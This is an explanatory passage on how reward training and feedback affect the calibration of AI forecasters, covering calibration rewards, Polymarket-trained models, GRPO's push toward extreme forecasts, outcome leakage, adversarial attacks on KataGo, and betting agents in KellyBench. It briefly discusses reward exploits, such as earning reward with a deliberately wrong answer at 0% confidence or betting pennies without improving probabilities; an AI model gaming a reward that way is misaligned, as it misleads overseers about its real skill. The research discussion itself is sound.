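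*RL-ARC* retrained three models on mathematics with the calibration reward, and their ECE on other kinds of question was between 0.20 and 0.28. The paper's own method reduced this to between 0.16 and 0.19. This method has the model state a second confidence, $r$, that its reasoning is sound. The reward subtracts a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ for a right answer and a multiple of $r^2$ for a wrong one.

Part of that improvement may come from a built-in bias toward lower confidence. If both multiples are $\lambda$, the confidence that earns the most is

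$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)},$$

which is lower than $p$ for any uncertain answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a model does best to state 54% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. This reduces ECE wherever models are overconfident, but doesn't by itself help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the new kinds of question, AUROC stayed the same for two of the three models and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for the third.

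Models trained with a calibration reward can also contradict themselves. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question many times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other questions. Totals for the model rewarded only for correctness were much further off. The researchers expect longer training on more varied questions to help, but they trained each model on a single kind of question.

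## Training forecasters on events that have resolved

Developers now train language models on real, one-time events, much as bettors train themselves. They collect questions whose answers are now known, such as whether a candidate won an election, and show the model only information from before the outcome. The model states a probability $f$ and receives the reward $-(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward is minus the Brier score, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its best estimate of the event's probability. Because the probability is the model's only answer, it can't earn a high reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

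### What one outcome reveals

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 |

The event happens seven times in ten, and each time it does, the overconfident forecasts score better than the honest one. Their average score is worse only because they score so much worse the other three times. Feedback from a single event is therefore more likely to favour an overconfident forecast than the honest one.

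After a hundred such events, the 80% forecaster is still ahead about 11% of the time, because sometimes more than 75 of the events happen. The expected difference between the two forecasters' scores reaches two standard errors only after about 340 events. Each election happens only once, so a model has to learn from different questions that have something in common, and it has to work out which ones do.

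### Comparing forecasts within a group

Most of these projects use GRPO, the method that Ma and colleagues used for mathematics. Here each group consists of several forecasts for the same question, and a program scores them all against the question's actual outcome. Standard GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

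The division looks harmless, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that it can push forecasts to extremes. Take four forecasts of the 70% event:

| Forecast | Difference from group average if it happens | Difference if it doesn't | Average difference | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
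| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The honest forecast of 70% gains the most without the division, but with it, 70% loses slightly and 90% gains the most. All four forecasts lean toward "yes", so their rewards are three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.168, compared with 0.057). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident miss relative to the gain from a confident hit. In this example, the updates favor the same forecasts as they would if the event had an 87% chance and there were no division.

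The problem gets worse as training continues. If all the forecasts in a large group are close to $f$ and the true chance is $p$, Bereket and Leskovec's approximation for the average update implies that training aims at a probability $\tilde p$ with

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

A group that forecasts 70% is drawn toward a target of 84%. Once it gets there, the target moves to 93%, and so on. This happens unless the event's true chance is exactly 50%. The same formula holds for log loss.

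Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", using log loss as the reward. The model trained with standard GRPO forecast 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the model trained without the division. Both had an accuracy of 75%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is.

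They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments to predict whether turning down one gene in a cell makes a set of other genes respond strongly. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, again with almost the same accuracy. The 0.292 comes from late in training, long after the model's score on validation questions had started falling, so stopping earlier would have harmed calibration less. Two other common training methods that don't divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models.

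The effect also appears with news events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. The division made both the Brier score and the log loss steadily worse, whichever one was used as the reward, and hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. It mostly harmed calibration and did little harm to discrimination. They also prove that on questions with more than two possible outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, though in their runs it made forecasts too extreme.

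A developer can therefore have real outcomes and a proper scoring rule and still train an overconfident forecaster.

### Ten thousand Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each question appeared once, in chronological order, with news headlines published before a randomly chosen date.

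Standard GRPO again led to extreme forecasts. Without further safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model wrote that this was extremely unlikely and then answered 0. Leaving out the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and for forecasts without an explanation.

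They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned benchmark from the reward and doesn't divide by the spread. For the final versions, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the final versions on 1,265 Polymarket questions from after the training period, counting a missing forecast as 0.25.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
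| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved both measures. The combined ReMax forecast also beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, by a statistically significant margin, although combining seven forecasts may account for some of that lead. The trained models' calibration was close to the market's. With this many questions sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. The market's large advantage in Brier score must therefore come mostly from better discrimination.

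Turtel and colleagues also simulated one-share bets on every question, adding one cent to each price for costs. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts cost $433 and made a profit of $52, while those based on o1's forecasts made $39. Almost all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance at betting against it.

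These profits are weak evidence of calibration. A one-share bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price, so the model bet no more when its forecast was 95% than when it was 55%. With Kelly stakes, which grow with the gap between forecast and price, the same forecasts would probably have lost money, because the market's probabilities were much closer to the outcomes overall. The researchers excluded only questions with no trading at all, so some of the prices near 50% may have come from markets with few traders, where real bets would have moved the price.

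### Learning to search for evidence

The 14-billion-parameter model was given its headlines. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search during training, so that the reward could also improve how it gathers evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model had standard tools for searching the web, reading pages and looking up financial data, but they hid the market price from it.

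Training reduced ECE by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. The reduction was 34% in a version where the model could see the market price and 39% in one where it couldn't search. The agreement between versions makes the improvement more credible, since ECE is noisy on a test of only 265 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. The two models were also scored on somewhat different sets of questions, because ECE covers only the forecasts a model gave. The untrained model gave a forecast on only 79% of questions, and the trained one on nearly all of them.

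Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model beat every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. That margin is too small to support a ranking. If two forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points, the difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Over 265 questions, the standard error is then about 0.012, six times the reported lead. Establishing a lead of 0.002 would take about 40,000 questions. On the 104 questions with market prices between 30% and 70%, the lead grew to 0.007, but the standard error would be about 0.02.

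Both models also did worse than the 0.25 that anyone would score by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those priced between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189 on them. The result does show that a small model can roughly match a much larger one at about 5% of the cost, though neither does well on this task.

When the models could see the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, so they were mostly copying it. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores more than the smaller models' scores, so showing the price to only one of two forecasters can reverse their ranking.

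Training on outcomes could help a model find better evidence or judge the same evidence better. Ye and colleagues separated these effects by saving the articles GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then having each version of the model forecast from each set. Their Brier score sums the squared errors across all possible answers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
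|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by the untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Forecasts by the trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Most of the gain came from better use of the same articles. The trained model was still better by 0.035 without any articles, so training also taught it to state more sensible probabilities in general.

Training had improved the forecaster considerably, but its forecasts were still much worse than the crowd's. Its log loss was 0.40 higher on average, so someone who placed Kelly bets on its forecasts at the crowd's odds would typically lose a third of their remaining money on each question and eventually be ruined.

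### Replacing outcomes with market prices

Because single outcomes are noisy, a developer could reward the model for matching a market price instead of the outcome. For an event with a 70% probability, one outcome has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. A price that is typically off by five points is therefore as informative as about 84 outcomes, provided that its errors are random.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) first tested how much noisy feedback hurts, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded one model for coming close to the right answer. For a second, he treated the right answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random outcome, so 60 became 100 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. He rewarded a third only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first model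 answered about 75% correctly, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. The model trained on random outcomes therefore did worse than the one that got no feedback on its answers. But 512 outcomes is very few, since it takes about 340 to tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance even when every event has the same chance.

Levy then trained small models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, with a short news summary as input and the current price as the target. After training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average log loss of 0.42 against the market's probabilities, down from 1.66. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the market, not that it can predict events. If prices are too high for longshots, a model trained on them will learn that error, and more data won't remove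 it.

The models trained on actual outcomes, which could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes, but the comparison is a poor test of that explanation because the questions and sources of information also differed. In a note from October 2026, he says he regrets keeping GRPO's division by the spread and that keeping it weakens his results on outcomes. However, the division usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it doesn't obviously explain this failure. The Polymarket experiments with larger models and more questions show that outcomes can work as a training target.

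When similar situations recur, how often each outcome followed them in the past can be a less noisy training target than a single result, and it doesn't require a market. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model based on the result of each game failed. Rewarding it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions made it as well calibrated as the betting market, as long as the training didn't alter the model's written reasoning. A developer can't do this for a ceasefire negotiation, which has few close precedents.

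### Learning how often the answer is yes

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the model learning that the answer to most of the questions is "no". In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions generated from the news, without GRPO's division. The answer was "yes" for 27% of these questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions. After training, the model gave low probabilities much more often. Depending on the scoring rule, ECE fell from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.095, while AUROC rose only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751.

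A forecaster who always predicted the base rate of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186 and the best trained one 0.165, so both predicted better than the base rate alone. But a model that has learned that most dramatic events in the news don't happen will give "yes" too low a probability on a set of questions where half of them do.

All five scoring rules in this experiment were proper, but they didn't work equally well. Log loss gave the lowest ECE. The worst result came from a rule that barely distinguishes between forecasts far from 50%, so a model gained little by correcting a 15% that should have been 5%. The comparison used only one trained model per rule. When the researchers repeated the training for log loss and the Brier score, the small differences in overall performance between the two varied from run to run.

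### Leaked outcomes

A test on past events doesn't measure forecasting skill if the model already has the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In parametric leakage, the model's pretraining text includes the outcome. In feature leakage, the evidence supplied with the question includes information from after the forecast date.

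Leaks during training can also make a model overconfident. Suppose reports of progress in peace talks lead to an agreement 60% of the time, but a search engine misdates some articles written after agreements were signed. If this raises the agreement rate to 80% among the reports the model sees, the model will learn to forecast 80%, which will be too high when it forecasts the real future.

The choice of questions can leak information even when the articles don't. If a developer in June collects resolved questions about whether a minister will resign by December, every answer is "yes", because questions about ministers still in office remain open. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. They also used another model to look for headlines that revealed later events, and they never trained on the same question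 twice, since a second pass teaches the model the answers. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results dated after the forecast, and had a language model check the remaining results.

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet prevents such leaks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates about 500 questions every evening, such as what the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will be. The model searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the following evening the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved for three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

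Because of the delay, the system couldn't find an outcome in time for about 36% of the questions and discarded them. The models could also visit prediction-market and betting sites, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds there. That would make the forecasts better without improving the models' own judgment.

### New kinds of question

After training on yes-or-no questions, the FutureWorld models also did better on multiple-choice questions and on numerical forecasts, such as the price of pigs in China. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on Polymarket events, and its Brier score on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions, improved from 0.612 to 0.528. In both cases the new questions were still about current events, and the models could use the same kind of search as in training.

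Changing how a model gets its evidence can matter more than changing the subject. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, a Qwen3-8B model trained on about 50,000 questions made from news articles, with relevant passages supplied. The questions ask for a name or a place as well as a probability. Training with the Brier score plus a point for a right answer worked better than training with the Brier score alone. A later version, *Curating the Future*, reports that training on the generated questions without careful selection made the model worse.

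Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air and had the model search for itself. Its Brier score on their Polymarket questions was 0.731 before training and 0.765 after. The difference is within the margin of error, but there was no sign of the improvement the method had produced elsewhere. Searches and other tool calls fell from 12.4 to 8.3 per forecast, perhaps because the model had learned to forecast from whatever evidence it was given.

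OpenForecaster's developers report that calibration also improved on questions that aren't forecasts, including the obscure facts of SimpleQA and the graduate-level science of GPQA. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA was still poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.34. Training on news events may transfer better because the events cover many subjects and range from near-certain to very unlikely, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training on the same model.

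## Win estimates in agents trained by playing against each other

A program that learns a game by playing against itself can generate as many results as its developers can pay for, whereas a model that forecasts real events can only learn from events that have happened. The program also always has an opponent of its own strength. If feedback and competition were enough to make an agent well calibrated, such a program should be well calibrated.

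### How a Go program learns its chance of winning

The standard test case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses both to look ahead before each move. KataGo learns from games it plays against itself in this way. Training moves the probabilities toward the moves the search rated best, and the win estimate toward the actual result. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single data-centre chip when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for its weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

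KataGo's training scores the win estimate by log loss. Suppose the network can't tell 1,000 positions apart, and the player to move won from 620 of them. Estimating 62% for all of them gives an average loss of 0.66, while estimating 90% gives 0.94. Because training minimizes this loss, it pulls the estimate toward the share of games won. A reward based only on correctness doesn't do this for a language model's stated confidence. KataGo's network also has a separate output for moves, so the win estimate doesn't have to serve as a decision too.

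But this only favours calibration on average over the positions that come up in training, and a rare mistake hardly affects the average. Suppose one self-play game in 100,000 reaches a kind of position where the estimate is 99% and the player loses. The log loss for that position is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, but this adds less than 0.00005 to the average. A calibration test on the program's own games would miss the mistake too.

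The program also estimates its chance of winning against a copy of itself, not against a human. At the start of an even game the estimate should be close to 50%, although KataGo would beat almost any human from there. If both copies misjudge a position in the same way, neither tries to exploit the error. Self-play has no equivalent of the better-informed trader who could profit from such an error in a betting market.

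### Opponents that KataGo had never met

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It learned to steer the game toward an unusual formation that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then to capture it. Against the strongest KataGo network of the time, its results depended on how much KataGo searched:

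| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

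Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, so a single Elo rating can't represent its strength.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, then it fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. Estimating a 99% chance of winning in games that are lost 97% of the time gives a log loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for always estimating 50%. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually. It had learned them in a similar way, but from games that contained these positions, so the lack of such positions in KataGo's training seems to matter more than the method of fitting estimates to results.

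KataGo learned to predict games against itself, and a copy of KataGo might also have missed the chance to capture. The 99% estimate may therefore have been more accurate for self-play than it appears, but that would make it no more useful against other opponents. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

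### How much the defences helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting one in 1,250 of its self-play games from positions of the dangerous kind, 80 times as often as in the illustration above. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a newer network that searched just 32 steps per move. But after more training, the adversary used a slight variation on the same strategy to win 47% of games against that network when it searched 4,096 steps per move, and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

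In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer. They also tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

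| Defence | Search steps per move | Best new adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, network from December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, network from May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, it won nearly all its games against every earlier adversary. One new adversary needed less than 5% of KataGo's computing power to win 81% of games at 512 search steps, but it won only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, with differences that look slight to a human. KataGo had learned to counter the versions it had seen, but not the attack in general.

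Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. If a program only plays an equal with the same habits, training may do little to make it explore strategies that neither of them uses. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but didn't test this. The results mean that playing even an enormous number of games does little to calibrate win estimates for positions that rarely occur in them.

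### Why learned action values are too high

KataGo fits its estimate to the final result of a game. Many other RL agents learn partly from their own estimates, which creates a bias even in familiar situations. These agents learn an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A popular method called Q-learning moves this value toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

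where $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 1.54. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. The best of ten runs of a useless training method looks too good for the same reason.

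The agent then uses the inflated value to update its estimates for earlier situations. If every step has ten equally good actions, fresh errors of the same size keep appearing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the overestimate $B$ settles at nearly 14, the solution to $B = 0.9\,(B + 1.54)$.

More experience reduces random errors, but a neural network can also be wrong because it treats different situations as similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that errors from any source can bias the estimates upward. It also reports that DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, substantially overestimated values in some Atari video games, though it played many Atari games as well as humans. An agent can play well with inflated values because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change which action is ranked best. Uneven errors do more harm, since they can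 make a bad action look like the best.

Double Q-learning addresses the upward bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0 in the ten-action example, which removes the bias. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method this way.

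Using two sets of estimates can replace the upward bias with a downward one. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. With one estimate of each action, the higher estimate averages 1.20, which is above the better action's true value. With two sets, the first is used to choose an action and the second to estimate its value. The better action is chosen 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. This is too low for the better action, but it equals the average reward an agent would get by choosing actions from the first set.

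In practice, the two sets of estimates are rarely independent. The common version, Double DQN, chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy of that network, so the two share many of their errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half the bias (0.77) remains in the ten-action example. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

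### Beating professionals without knowing how they play

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas Hold'em. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) lists it among the programs that approximate an equilibrium instead of trying to exploit particular opponents. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The usual way to find one is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, calculates how much better each alternative action would have done, and chooses actions more often the more they would have improved its past results. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy across these games approaches an equilibrium.

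A simplified last round of betting shows why such a strategy doesn't require accurate beliefs about the opponent. The pot holds 100 chips, and the opponent is equally likely to have a hand that beats the program's or a worthless one. The opponent always bets 100 with the winning hand and may bluff with the worthless one. The table shows the average number of chips the program collects per hand, minus what it pays to call.

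| Program's strategy | Opponent always bluffs | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always call | 50 | 0 |
| Never call | 0 | 50 |
| Call half the time | 25 | 25 |

Calling half the time is the equilibrium strategy, and it earns 25 chips no matter how often the opponent bluffs. To earn more, a program has to judge whether the opponent bluffs with more or less than half of the worthless hands, and it earns less than 25 if it misjudges.

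An equilibrium program calculates probabilities for the opponent's cards as if the opponent also played the equilibrium. In this game, an equilibrium player bluffs with half of its worthless hands, so a third of its bets are bluffs. Against a professional who never bluffs, the one-in-three estimate would be badly wrong, but the program would still earn its 25 chips. Its results are therefore no evidence that its probabilities for real opponents' cards are calibrated.

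The guarantee holds only for two players. With six, an equilibrium strategy can lose, for example if two opponents' mistakes happen to help each other. Pluribus's success is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow from the theory.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models play without this kind of preparation. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them at two-player Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program that trained on hundreds of millions of hands against itself and doesn't adapt to its opponents. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, while folding every hand would have lost about 65. Strong professionals win around 5 per 100 hands in their usual games.

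Provost and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning and play that the models don't seem to consider the probabilities of the different hands an opponent could hold. Even GPT-5.3 misread its own cards about 2% of the time, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Wrong beliefs cost these models money, but the losses alone don't show how well calibrated the models' probabilities were.

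Nobody scored the models' probabilities in the largest tournament either. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands and were ranked by chips won. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The models saw both players' cards after every hand, which is far better feedback than human players get.

Singla and colleagues compared the win probabilities that seven models mentioned in their reasoning with calculated probabilities. This comparison makes up only 40% of a model's prediction score. Another 40% is for correctly naming its own hand, and the rest is for using terms such as "range" and "blocker", so a model can improve its score without improving its probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the prediction score and eight other measures. With only 1,000 hands, luck could explain much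 of the difference between these rankings.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored stated probabilities directly. They tested three small open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five games, including two simplified forms of poker. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate request, stated the probability of each thing the opponent could be hiding. The researchers compared these probabilities with those that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. They measured the gap as the amount of probability that would have to be moved to make the two sets match.

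In Kuhn poker, for example, the deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king, and each player gets one card. If a player has the queen, the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king. If the opponent moves first and bets, the equilibrium probability of the king rises to 75%, because an equilibrium player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack. A model whose estimate stays at 50% is off by 25 percentage points.

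Across the games, the three models' estimates were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. Estimates that gave every possibility the same probability would have been off by about 0.35. But the models would have done better on average by ignoring what their opponents did and keeping the probabilities from the start of the game, which would have been off by only about 0.2.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because some of their opponents didn't play the equilibrium strategy. One always bet, so its bets in Kuhn poker gave no information about its card. Against that opponent, an estimate of 50% is correct but still counts as an error of 0.25.

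The models' actions were also only weakly related to their stated beliefs. They chose an action that was best given those beliefs between 39% and 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choice. The mismatch may be partly because the request for beliefs and the request for an action described the opponent differently. *Instrumenting Failure* tests small models without long reasoning, so leading models may well do better.

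A model's stated beliefs may also be less accurate than the information it has, as in the HotpotQA experiment. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that researchers could recover an opponent's strategy significantly better from a model's internal activity than from its answers.

A model can even win with very inaccurate beliefs. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a form of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but either player can secretly make a different piece the royal one. Each turn, the model chose a move and stated the probability that each enemy piece was royal. It captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal. A calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times, but the model was right once. Captures are a hard test because players tend to keep their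 royal piece out of reach, but a calibrated player would have allowed for that. The model could still win games, presumably in part because capturing the wrong piece also weakens the opponent.

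## AI agents that bet through a season or a tournament

Training changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. When the model later works as an agent, its weights usually stay fixed, so it can learn from results only by reading them, keeping notes and rewriting its own programs. Several tests from 2026 had AI models bet on or forecast football matches under these conditions. These tests can measure how well calibrated the models are after training, and whether they correct themselves when results come in. The effect of training a model on the same wins and losses remains untested, because the weights aren't updated to make mistakes less likely.

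### A season with £100,000

KellyBench (Grady et al., April 2026) simulates the 2023/24 season of the English Premier League. The agent starts with £100,000 and works through 120 matchdays. On each matchday, it sees the matches and the bookmakers' odds, can revise its prediction programs, and bets on results or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. It then gets the results and detailed player statistics. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

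If $W_t$ is the agent's money before matchday $t$, its reward for that day is

$$r_t = \log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

The reward is the change in the natural log of the agent's bankroll, so growing £100,000 to £110,000 gives 0.095 and shrinking it to £90,000 gives −0.105. When an agent stakes the full Kelly amount at fair odds, its reward equals the market's log loss minus its own, so this reward favours accurate probabilities.

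The bookmakers' margin, about 5.3%, weakens that link. Suppose a match has two equally likely outcomes and the margin falls evenly on both, so that a bet paying £1 costs 52.65p either way. An agent that puts the first outcome's chance anywhere between 47.35% and 52.65% should not bet on the match, so its reward is the same across that range. An agent with no advantage over the bookmakers does best by betting pennies all season, however bad its probabilities are. KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training, but a model trained on them might learn to bet less before its probabilities improved.

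Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. The last column shows the agents' log loss minus the market's on the bets the agents placed.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per run | Extra log loss per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
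| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything.

The two best models lost little partly because they bet little. With full Kelly stakes at fair odds, an extra log loss of 0.016 on each of 115 bets would leave a bettor with about 16% of the starting money. GPT-5.4 kept 92% of its starting money. In one run, it concluded that it had no advantage over the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

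An agent's probabilities can be too high on the bets it places even if they are right on average. Suppose the market correctly gives many bets a 50% chance of winning, and the agent's estimates of those chances have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The agent bets only when its estimate is above the break-even probability of 52.65%. Its estimates for the bets it places average about 56%, but the true chance is 50%. For the same reason, when an agent makes noisy estimates of the values of several actions, the highest estimate tends to be too high.

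Newly promoted teams show how such errors arise. Luton Town hadn't played in the top division since 1992, so the agents had no Premier League matches from which to estimate its strength. In one run, GLM-5 identified the missing data as the source of its apparent advantage on Luton's matches and stopped betting on them. But it kept betting freely on the other two promoted teams, Burnley and Sheffield United, which also had little recent data.

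Grady and colleagues found systematic misjudgment of draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. This is less conclusive than it sounds because all 25 runs used the same season, which had 82 draws in 380 matches (21.6%), against a historical average of 97. If each match had a 25% chance of a draw, a total that low would occur by chance in about one season out of 13. An agent that relied on the historical rate would therefore have looked miscalibrated even though its estimate was reasonable. But some agents gave every match the same chance of a draw, which a good forecaster wouldn't do.

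### Correct diagnoses that changed nothing

In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct staking function that took a probability, the odds and the money available, and returned a quarter of the Kelly stake. At even odds and a 60% chance of winning, it would have staked 5% of the money, and it would never have staked more than 25% on any bet. But Kimi kept getting the format of its commands wrong, and its betting program never called the function. The run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000 on Burnley against Luton, which was 98% of the money Kimi had left.

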